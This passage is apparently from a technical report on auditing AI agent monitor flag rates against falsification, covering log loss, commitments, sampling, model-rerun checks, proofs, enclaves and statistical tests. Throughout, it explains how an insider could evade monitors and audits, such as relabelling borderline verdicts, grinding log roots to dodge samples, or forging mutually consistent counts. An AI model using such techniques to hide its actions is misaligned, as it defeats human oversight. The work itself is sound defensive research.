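The test also left 12 torn lines, and the software that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning. In five repetitions at each level, a file lock, which makes the processes take turns, stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

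These figures come from one Windows computer, and other systems will lose different amounts. The pattern still matters for safety metrics because the log was least complete when activity was highest. If many agents misbehave at once, the burst of activity could cause the log to lose the evidence. A daily total can hide ten minutes of heavy loss, so the operator should also compare totals for the busiest periods.

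### Microsoft's lost security logs

In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of the security logs that its cloud customers use to detect intruders. Starting around 23:00 UTC on 2 September, a bug made some of Microsoft's background monitoring programs fail while uploading log data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes this account from Microsoft's own review, in which the company traced the bug to a fix for another fault in the log collection service. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and had a partial workaround two weeks later, but could not recover some of the data.

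Digitpatrox reports that the cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. It stopped the uploads while the rest of the monitoring agent kept working. A heartbeat sent through the upload queue would have stopped along with the data, but one sent from a part of the program that was still working would have continued and given false reassurance.

The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which searches logs for attacks. Microsoft found the loss itself, and customers learned of it from a private notice. They could hardly have found it by reconciliation, because the sign-ins and the logging both run on Microsoft's machines, and few customers would have had their own complete count of sign-ins. A daily total from the sign-in servers, sent separately from the logs, would have given them a count to check the logs against.

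Microsoft also revised the dates of the loss. Its notice to customers, which Business Insider quoted in the first press report, gave the period as 2 to 19 September, and a later review extended it to 3 October for some services. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft fixed the problem by rolling back a service change and said it was unrelated to a security breach. Even so, an intruder active in those weeks would have left less evidence, and a customer's count of suspicious sign-ins for September would be too low by an unknown amount.

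### When two records share a feed

According to Digitpatrox, some customers of Microsoft's code-signing service also received bills that were too low because signing records were missing. The same loss reduced both the log and the bill, so a customer who compared these seemingly separate records that month could have found that they matched exactly.

The same thing would happen in case A if the gateway's count reached the operator through the collector that dropped the log entries. Both totals would be 98,000, and the reconciliation would show no difference. To rule this out, the operator has to trace each record back to the point where software first wrote it and list every component that both paths use. The comparison cannot reveal a loss that occurs in or before a shared component.

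A method that ecologists use to count fish shows how much depends on independence. Suppose the log holds 98,000 calls, a second recorder holds 99,000, and 97,020 calls appear in both. If each recorder misses calls independently of the other, an estimate of the true total is

98,000 × 99,000 / 97,020 = 100,000

Together the two recorders hold 99,980 different calls, so we estimate that both missed 20. Suppose instead that one outage causes all the second recorder's losses, and that the log loses the same 1,000 calls along with 1,000 others. All 98,000 calls in the log then also appear in the second record. The formula gives 98,000 × 99,000 / 98,000 = 99,000, which implies that there were no calls that both recorders missed, when in fact there were 1,000.

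People can create the same agreement on purpose. Someone who controls both feeds can falsify them consistently, and reconciliation will then find nothing.

### Tesla's missing crash data

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the decisive record came from the source system, the car itself. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla Model S killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The driver said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. For much of the case, Tesla maintained that it had never received the car's full crash data.

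The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how such data normally travel:

1. After a crash, the car's computer packs the data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla.
2. Tesla's system enters the snapshot in an index under the identifier of the car's computer.
3. The system splits the snapshot into separate files, stores them, and enters them in a second index under a trip identifier.

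Tesla said that it searched both indexes, found neither identifier, and concluded that the car had not sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the computer also held the server's confirmation of receipt. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

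Searching a second index added little, because the same intake process filled both. An empty search result could mean that the snapshot never arrived, that the system failed to index it, or that someone removed the index entries. The car's record of the transfer ruled out the first explanation but did not show which of the other two was correct.

That question remained in dispute. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla software engineer testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. A jury later found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, and the verdict cost the company $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, though Claims Journal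 (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

The car nearly lost its copy too, because it automatically marked the snapshot for deletion once the server confirmed receipt. This was standard practice at Tesla. Such deletion saves space but removes the one record that could show that the central store is wrong. A source system can avoid the problem using little storage by deleting the bulky data and keeping their hash and the signed receipt.

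### Crash reports that arrived months late

Tesla's reports to the government had a different problem, which was delay. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA (2025) found that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch and others one after another. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

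NHTSA opened an inquiry into delays in Tesla's crash reports on 19 August 2025, according to its *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The delays were visible in the reports, from the gap between the crash date and the report date. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 reports that might have been late. Until those reports arrived, any count of Tesla's crashes based on its reports was too low.

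NHTSA could use dates to find late reports, but it needed other records to find crashes that Tesla never reported. It had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla and that might be missing from Tesla's reports. In its September letter, NHTSA asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. In the revised letter, sent on 10 October, it dropped that request and asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a specific crash that, according to a news article, had killed four people.

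Other questions in the October letter resemble the steps of a reconciliation. NHTSA asked how Tesla learns that a data feed has failed, when outages had occurred since August 2021, and which reports each outage had affected. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching the older data in which its systems had missed crashes, and which sources might still be incomplete.

One of NHTSA's questions concerned complaints that Tesla's own data, such as its cars' telemetry, do not corroborate. If a company reported only the crashes its telemetry confirmed, its crash reports would not be independent of its telemetry. When a car's connection failed, a complaint might be the only evidence of the crash, and the company would discard it. NHTSA's question does not establish that Tesla did this. Money Talks News reported in *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) that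 the inquiry was still open in late April 2026.

### Two accounts from the same platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to send a record of each content-moderation decision, such as the removal of a post, to a public database. The platforms also publish their own reports with totals. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, compared the database records with the reports for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, using all 353 million records these platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and the platform X had the most inconsistencies.

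The comparison could show that something was wrong, but often not whether the report or the database was at fault. A report that gives only totals has no identifiers to match with individual records. If the database contains a million fewer removals than the report, the platform may have failed to submit them, or it may have used a wider definition of "removal" in the report. The report and the database may also cover different periods. A reconciliation therefore starts by setting the period and the unit to be counted.

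Agreement would have been weak evidence too, because each platform writes both accounts and may draw them from the same internal system. An AI developer's incident list has the same weakness if it can only be compared with the developer's own safety report. In content moderation, the users whose posts were removed have a more independent record, because platforms generally have to notify them of the decision and the reasons. But the database must not contain personal data, so users cannot check by name whether the platform submitted their case.

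## Recomputing the metric from the committed records

Even when the log and the gateway agree on every call, the published rate depends on what the operator chooses to count. On the day with 100,000 calls and 250 flags, the harness might also make 25,000 status checks of its own, which the log correctly records under a separate type. If the operator starts to count these as tool calls, the rate falls from 0.25% to 250 / 125,000, or 0.20%, even though every record is still accurate and the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

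Moving a threshold can change the rate more. Suppose the monitor gives each call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the operator flags every call that scores at least 0.80. If 110 of the 250 flagged calls scored below 0.90, raising the threshold to 0.90 cuts the flags to 140 and the rate to 0.14%.

A filter for test traffic can also remove real calls that the agent made in a folder named "test". An operator can split the label "flagged" into "suspicious" and "needs review" and count only the first. An operator can also install a new monitor that flags less. Any of these changes may have a good reason, so outsiders will find them hard to challenge afterwards.

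In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on 500 questions from a multiple-choice test. Excluding the about 50 answers that their software could not parse raised the model's score from 51.4% to 57.4%. They report both figures, but an operator could report only one.

### Fixing the definition before the data arrive

The remedy is for the operator to make these choices before it can know which of them will look best:

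1. Before the period begins, the operator publishes the metric's definition: the unit, the numerator and denominator, the filters, the threshold, the cut-off and the treatment of calls with no verdict. It adds hashes of the code and the monitor, and lodges everything with the outside party that receives its checkpoints.
2. At the cut-off, it commits to the inputs, meaning the log entries, the gateway's records and the monitor's verdicts, with a Merkle root for each.
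3. As the code runs, the operator also commits to each intermediate table: after removing duplicates, after filtering, and after attaching the verdicts.
4. A second party obtains the inputs and the code, checks them against the hashes, runs the computation again and compares every table.

A second party who gets 0.25% where the operator published 0.15% knows that something is wrong, but can't tell where from the final number alone. They can find the step by comparing the tables in order until one differs. In case B, if somebody changed 100 labels after the monitor issued its verdicts, the filtered tables would match but the labelled tables would not.

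The code must give the same tables every time, or the comparison produces false alarms. It should sort the rows, take dates from the records instead of the computer's clock, and use fixed versions of its software libraries.

Running the same code again repeats its bugs, so a better test is to have someone write a second program from the published definition alone. If the two programs disagree, the definition may be ambiguous.

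An operator can still publish ten definitions in advance and later quote whichever gives the lowest rate. To prevent this, the operator has to name its headline metric beforehand and report the results for all ten definitions.

### When the monitor changes

Operators will want to replace a monitor when a better one becomes available, and a fixed definition shouldn't prevent that. To separate the effect of the new monitor from a change in the agent's behaviour, the operator can run both monitors on the same committed calls. Suppose this gives:

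| | New monitor flags | New monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor flags | 220 | 30 |
| Old monitor passes | 180 | 99,570 |

The rate rises from 0.25% to 0.40% although the calls are identical. Multiplying all the earlier rates by 1.6 is valid only if the agent's mix of behaviour has stayed the same, because the 180 extra flags might all concern one kind of command that the agent hardly used last year. If the operator still has the contents of the old calls, it can run the new monitor on them and publish the revised rates beside the originals. If not, it should mark a break in the series. The operator should also check the 30 calls that only the old monitor flagged, since the new one may be missing a kind of call that it should flag.

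A monitor's behavior can change without a new version number. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks stopped its models from choosing the most likely next words. A monitor running on this service could have judged calls differently during those weeks while keeping the same name. A hash of the monitor's weights would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the software that ran the model.

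### Re-examining a random sample

Recomputing the rate doesn't correct labels that the monitor got wrong from the start, so somebody has to look at the calls again. An auditor who checks n of N calls, k of which have a false label, misses all k with a probability of roughly

(1 − n/N)^k

For the 100 false labels in case B, this falls to 5% when n is about 2,950. An auditor therefore has to re-examine about 3,000 of the 100,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer falsifications need far larger samples:

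| False labels among 100,000 | Calls to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3,000 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A sample of 3,000 will contain three of the 100 false labels on average. If the auditor finds exactly three, the 95% interval for the whole log is 21 to 292 false labels, which puts the flag rate between 0.17% and 0.44%. The auditor can then reject the published 0.15% but can't estimate the true rate precisely.

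Auditors can save work by concentrating on risky calls. They need to check about 3% of any group that contains all 100 false labels, so if all 100 are among 5,000 commands that open password files, 150 checks are enough. An insider who knows this will relabel other calls, so part of the sample should still come from the whole log.

The operator must not be able to predict which 3,000 calls the auditor will check, or it could label those correctly and falsify others. It therefore has to commit to the records before anyone draws the sample.

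The sample should be drawn using a number that nobody could know when the operator committed to the log, such as the next value from a public randomness service. Hashing this number together with the log's root gives a list of calls that anyone can reproduce. The root alone isn't enough, even though it doesn't exist until the log is final, because the operator can try different roots before committing to one. An operator with 100 false labels can change some trivial field, compute the new root and see which calls it would select. One sample in 20 misses all the false labels, so the operator needs about 20 attempts on average to find a root that selects none of them.

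Graders make mistakes too. If a grader recognises only 80% of the calls that deserve a flag, the sample has to grow to about 3,700. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a grader who wrongly objects to 1% of harmless calls will raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of 3,000, compared with two or three correct ones, and would raise about as many false alarms on an honest log.

The auditor can ask two graders to judge each call separately, without seeing the original label, and count only the calls to which both object. If their errors are independent, false alarms drop from 30 to 0.3, but both will object to only 64% of the bad calls, so the sample has to be about 4,600. Graders tend to misjudge the same ambiguous calls, so there will usually be more false alarms than this. The auditor should measure the graders' agreement on calls with known answers before drawing conclusions from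 three objections.

### Running the model again

When the monitor is an AI model, an auditor can run it again on all 100,000 calls, but this isn't simple because the same input often gives different outputs. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with all deliberate randomness switched off.

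Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, get around this by comparing the model's internal numbers approximately. Their method works as follows:

1. While the model writes, the operator takes the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer, once every 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.
2. It encodes these values and their positions in 258 bytes and saves them with the output.
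3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged output through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than writing the text again.
4. It compares its values with the saved ones and accepts small differences.

The comparison splits each value into its order of magnitude (the exponent) and its digits. The output fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. In the tests, honest reruns on different graphics processors and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Secretly altering the instructions changed at least 67, and substituting another model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the limits after looking at these error statistics, so the error rate on new models or hardware could be higher. Saving the data took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking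 an output took 81 milliseconds.

The method has trouble with small changes, such as slight retraining or a few altered words in the instructions. Karvonen and colleagues identify a more serious gap for safety metrics, which is that the saved values show only that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. Someone who wants to turn "flagged" into "passed" can feed the false verdict through the real monitor and save the resulting values. If the operator commits to the original values as soon as the monitor answers, a later edit should not match them, but an earlier edit can still pass.

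Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, checks the choice of words. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate how far the logged token c fell short of the best one:

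gap = max over i of (s(i) + T·g(i)) − (s(c) + T·g(c))

Here s is the model's score, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. If the verifier gets a total of 14.2 for "flagged" and 9.1 for "passed", and the log records "passed", the gap is 5.1. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but it rarely explains one this large.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly on reruns. Token-DiFR distinguished a model from a cheaper, heavily compressed version almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1%. Its AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, was above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one of the three models when the verifier had to allow for several types of graphics processor. The method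 adds no overhead for the operator, and the verifier needs one pass through the model.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values as TOPLOC does. It detected heavy compression from only two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less saved data than earlier methods but, like TOPLOC, it cannot show who chose the words.

Applying Token-DiFR to case B means rerunning 100,000 one-word verdicts. If verdicts matched as often as ordinary text, an honest rerun could differ in up to 2,000 places, and the 100 false labels would be lost among them. The size of the gap helps to tell them apart, because rounding mostly flips close decisions. But an insider could still relabel calls that the monitor found borderline, where the gap would be small. Karvonen and colleagues did not test such edits. In their nearest experiment, a bug picked a random likely token 1% of the time, ten times as often as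 the false labels in case B. On the same model as before, averaging the gaps missed one form of the bug, while scores that emphasise rare large gaps found it.

Spot checks must also resemble normal use. Without the seed, a verifier can still test a service at temperature zero, where the noise has no effect, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for those requests.

TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most AI companies won't share those, and the logged calls may contain private data.

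### Proving the result without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator of an AI model can publish a commitment to the weights and then prove that the committed model gives a particular output for a particular input. The verifier can check this proof without access to the weights or a powerful computer.

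*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to published test results. The software translates a model into a list of arithmetic conditions and proves that the computation meets all of them. The operator can publish one proof per test question, which exposes every output, or combine them into a proof of the final score alone. If the proofs are combined, someone still has to audit the code that calculates the score.

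Proving one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters (weights) took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219 GB file, although checking the proof took under three seconds. South and colleagues therefore suggested "predict, then prove", in which the operator delivers the output immediately and proves it later, perhaps only when an auditor challenges it. If the auditor challenged a random sample, as described above, the operator would have to produce 3,000 proofs instead of 100,000.

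Proofs have since come to require much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds on a model with seven billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own measurements: a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor, and proofs of 18.78 MB that each took 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

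By default a FlashProve proof covers one token, which suits a monitor that answers "flagged" or "passed". If each call and the monitor's instructions fill the maximum of 1,024 tokens, the costs for the example would be roughly:

| | All 100,000 verdicts | A sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proofs, on one graphics processor | 259 hours | 8 hours |
| Storing them | 1.9 TB | 56 GB |
| Checking them, one after another | 20 days | 14 hours |

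In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses a different system to prove longer texts. Proving a 4,096-token request on a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, so 3,000 proofs would cost about $190. But the proofs leak information about the weights, and Solberg recommends them only for models whose weights are already public.

An operator can't use either system to prove the verdicts of an ordinary monitor after the fact, because both prove an integer version of the model, which calculates entirely in whole numbers. This avoids the rounding problem but changes some answers. In Solberg's main test, the integer model's first choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's integer model at every position.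 A one-word verdict has fewer chances to differ, but the operator would still have to use the integer model as its monitor from the start and measure how well it performs.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has machine-checked the mathematics of the FlashProve protocol but does not promise that the running code matches it. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights, a risk Anthropic has put off addressing.

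One compromise is to prove only part of the computation, which takes less compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to every intermediate value of a model's run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The verifier checks this path in 12 milliseconds, but sees the weights on it and learns little about the rest of the run.

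### Trusted hardware and physical attacks

Schnabl and colleagues rely on a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that Bindschaedler and colleagues proposed for their gateway. A safety test runs like this:

1. The protected environment, or enclave, starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the image and the key.
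2. The model's owner and the auditor check this statement. One sends the encrypted model, and the other sends the encrypted test code and data. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test and releases only the final score.
4. The hardware signs a second statement that links the score to the hashes, and the parties publish it in a transparency log.

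The same arrangement would work for a flag rate, with the committed log as the data and the published metric code as the test. Counting flags needs little computing power. Running the monitor again inside the enclave is expensive, at least in the prototype, which could not use a graphics processor:

| Where the model runs | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
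| Similar processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise this as 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. The second figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor, both without an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. At 1,000 tokens per call, rerunning a monitor on the 3,000 sampled calls would cost $174 and take one machine 19 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses graphics processors with built-in protection to cost about five times as much as normal, but they haven't built it.

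The signed statements are only as good as the hardware's secret keys. Schnabl and colleagues include people with physical access among the attackers their design should withstand, and they rely on memory encryption to stop them. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that undermine this protection on widely used processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that someone inserts between the processor and its memory:

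- Battering RAM, with a board that costs about $50, redirects encrypted memory in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.
- WireTap recovers the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its statements.
- TEE.fail recovers such keys from newer machines, including those with Intel's TDX, using equipment that costs less than $1,000.

An operator with a stolen key could sign a statement that an enclave had computed a flag rate of 0.15% when no enclave had run.

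Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. That position is defensible for cloud customers who mainly fear remote intruders. But it leaves a safety metric unprotected against physical attacks by the most obvious suspect, the operator, which can open its own machines if it runs its own data centre.

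The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro system. None of the three attacks targeted Nitro, but using it requires everyone involved to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware, so each reader can choose which signature to trust. A forger would then have to break every system, but the model or the test data could be exposed if any one of them were broken. An operator could instead rent the machines from a company that keeps the operator's staff out of the building, but readers would then have to trust that company rather than the operator.

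## Statistical and active tests for manipulated telemetry

Recomputing a flag rate from committed records gives the wrong answer if someone falsified the records before the operator committed to them. But false data sometimes disagree with other measurements, or follow a pattern that real data rarely follow, and analysts can test for both. They can also run active tests, in which they put something unpredictable into the system and check whether the telemetry reflects it.

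### Checking measurements against each other

Power companies use consistency tests to find bad meter readings. A control centre receives more readings than it strictly needs, and the physics of the grid relates them to each other:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the state, the quantities the control centre wants to know, and z is the list of measurements. The matrix H describes how each measurement depends on the state, and e is the measurement error. The control centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the measurements, then calculates the measurements Hx̂ that this state would produce without error. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. A large residual means at least one measurement is probably bad.

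The same test works on a flag rate. The state is two numbers, the true counts of passed and flagged calls. Suppose there are three measurements: a count of passed calls, a count of flagged calls and a total from the gateway. On the day in the example they are 99,750, 250 and 100,000, so the first two add up exactly to the third.

If someone lowers the flagged count to 150 and changes nothing else, the two counts add up to 99,900, which is 100 short of the total. When all three measurements are equally reliable, the best fit adjusts each by a third of this gap, or 33.3. The length of the residual is the square root of 3 × 33.3², or 57.7.

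Whether 57.7 is large depends on the size of the usual errors. Suppose late entries and clock differences give each measurement an error with a standard deviation of 20. Dividing 57.7 by 20 and squaring the result gives 8.3. On days without manipulation, this figure follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements and n the number of unknowns. Here there is 3 − 2 = 1 degree of freedom, so the figure exceeds 3.84 on 5% of such days. With the alarm threshold set at 3.84, a value of 8.3 would trigger an alarm.

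Ordinary errors can also hide an edit. With these numbers, the test would detect an edit of 100 calls about 82% of the time and an edit of 60 calls about 41% of the time.

### Changes that leave the residual as it was

The test also has a blind spot that no choice of threshold can remove, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved in work they first presented in 2009. Suppose an attacker picks any change c to the state and adds Hc to the measurements. The best fit then moves by exactly c, so the new residual is

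(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the original residual. The false readings are as consistent with each other as the true ones were, because they are what the meters would have shown if the state had changed by c.

In the example, let c move 100 calls from flagged to passed:

| Measurement | True value | Change | False value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed calls | 99,750 | +100 | 99,850 |
| Flagged calls | 250 | −100 | 150 |
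| Total | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

This is case B from the first section, and the residual is zero both before and after the change.

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n measurements can always find such a change. Here m − n is 1, so control of any two measurements is enough:

- Someone who controls the passed and flagged counts can move calls from one to the other.
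- Someone who controls the flagged count and the total can remove 100 calls from both.
- Someone who controls the passed count and the total can add 100,000 invented calls to both, which halves the flag rate.

The forger must therefore be unable to alter at least two of the three measurements. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in power grids, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set is one that determines the whole state, so any two of the three measurements form one here. The two must not share a collector or any other component that a forger could take over.

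Additional measurements make forgery harder. If every flagged call also opens a ticket in a system that another team runs, a forger who wants to hide 100 flags has to remove 100 tickets too. But a system with many measurements can still be vulnerable. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually had to compromise only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one state variable.

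This attack is difficult in a real power grid. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and has to tamper with meters that are often in guarded places. Falsifying a flag rate is much easier for an insider, who knows that passed and flagged calls add up to the total and may already have write access to both counts.

The proof applies to a simplified, linear model of the grid. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found the same weakness in the more realistic nonlinear model. They built false readings that obey the power-flow equations and can get past residual tests, and they conclude that grids also need other defences.

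### Suspicious patterns in a single series

Sometimes an analyst has only one series of numbers, such as an operator's daily flag rate over three years. Several patterns in such a series can suggest manipulation, but each can also have innocent causes.

| Pattern | How manipulation could cause it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Values bunch just below a threshold | Someone shaves a little off results that would narrowly exceed it | Staff pause the agent when it gets close to the limit |
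| Some digits are too common | People who invent numbers favour certain digits | Someone rounded the figures, or the system handles calls in batches of ten |
| The values vary too little | Someone copies a plausible value with small changes | The agent runs the same scheduled tasks every day |
| A stretch of data repeats exactly | Someone pasted old data over a bad period | A collector sent the same file twice |
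| The level jumps when the instrument changes | The old instrument was easier to manipulate | The new instrument is more sensitive |

Digit tests are easy to misuse. The best known relies on Benford's law: in many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Daily totals of tool calls don't span such a range. If they all lie between 90,000 and 110,000, every total starts with 9 or 1, so even an unaltered log fails the test.

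Final digits are more useful here. Among 200 daily totals, each final digit should occur about 20 times. If 45 totals end in 0 and the other digits share the rest evenly, the chi-squared statistic is 34.7. Unaltered data would produce a value above 16.9 only 5% of the time. An analyst would then ask whether anyone had rounded the totals.

To judge whether a series varies too little, an analyst needs to know how much it should vary. If each of 100,000 calls independently has a 0.25% chance of a flag, the daily number of flags has a standard deviation of about 16. A month of counts with a standard deviation of 5 would be extremely unlikely. Real counts usually have a standard deviation above 16 because the agent's work changes from day to day. However, a cap on daily alerts could make honest counts very steady.

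How suspicious a repeated stretch is depends on how detailed the data are. With 250 flags a day, about 84% of minutes contain none, so a ten-minute run of zeros will recur many times a day. A sequence of sixty response times recorded to the millisecond should almost never recur.

A forger who knows about these tests can avoid them all. Suppose an insider relabels each flagged call as "passed" with 40% probability. The daily counts then average 150 with a standard deviation of about 12, the same as in an honest log with a flag rate of 0.15%, so tests of the digits or the variance find nothing. The only trace is a drop in the flag rate on the day the relabelling began, and there is no drop if the insider has done it from the start.

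### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

Researchers have used several of these tests on China's air-pollution data. During the 2000s, city officials' performance evaluations included the number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic monitoring received full marks for air quality if more than 85% of the year's days qualified. The cities reported the data themselves.

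Many residents distrusted the results. Beijing's figures often differed starkly from those of the US Embassy there (Stoerk, 2015), but the embassy measured PM2.5, the finest particles, which did not count towards blue-sky days at the time. Researchers therefore had to look for signs of manipulation in the official figures themselves.

*Gaming in Air Pollution Data* examined the air pollution index in 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009 and found a significant break in the distribution at 100. The break was larger after 2003, when a national award began to depend on blue-sky days.

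However, an index can also have a break for mathematical reasons. The official formula converts concentrations to index points at a rate that changes at certain values. For sulphur dioxide, one of these values is 100, so even unmanipulated data would have a break there. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) avoided this problem by using confidential concentration data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010.

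They sorted the days into narrow ranges of concentration and estimated the density (how common each concentration was) separately on each side of the blue-sky limit. The test compares the two densities right at the limit:

θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

If θ is zero, there is no break. A value of −0.69 means that days just below the limit are twice as common as days just above it.

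Coarser particles, known as PM10, caused about 74% of the days above the limit. For PM10, 61 cities (55%), including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, had a significant surplus of days just below the limit. The other 50, including Shanghai, did not. If all 111 had reported honestly, the test should have flagged about six by chance. Ghanem and Zhang found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. A fault in the test is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would probably have affected the results for all three pollutants.

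Cities also took real measures to get below the limit, such as closing factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that these measures can make values cluster below the limit but can't create a sharp break, because no city controls its air that precisely. The break doesn't show how a city manipulated its data. The city could have invented numbers, or it could have discarded its worst hours and blamed faulty equipment, since a daily PM10 average needed only 12 valid hours of measurements, compared with 18 for the two gases.

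In a second analysis, Ghanem and Zhang compared pairs of similar cities, using visibility and other weather data to account for the true air quality. Signs of manipulation were more common on days with little wind and good visibility, when residents have less reason to doubt a favourable report.

The threshold test misses some kinds of manipulation, such as subtracting the same amount from every reading, which shifts the whole distribution without creating a break. The test also measures how confident one can be that a break exists, not how many days a city falsified. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing falsified between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days it reported each year.

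### Smokestacks and satellites

A second instrument lets researchers check a data series without relying on odd patterns within it. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from monitors inside coal plants' smokestacks with those from a NASA satellite that the plants could not influence. In July 2014, China lowered the limit for sulphur dioxide from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous ones.

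The concentrations reported by smokestack monitors fell by 13.9% across 256 plants in four provinces after the deadline. The satellite can't distinguish neighbouring plants, so Karplus and colleagues limited the comparison to 35 relatively isolated ones, each accounting for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

| Isolated plants | Fall according to smokestack monitors | Fall according to the satellite |
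|---|---|---|
| All regions | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Regions with a limit of 200 | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Regions with a limit of 50 | 51% | About zero |

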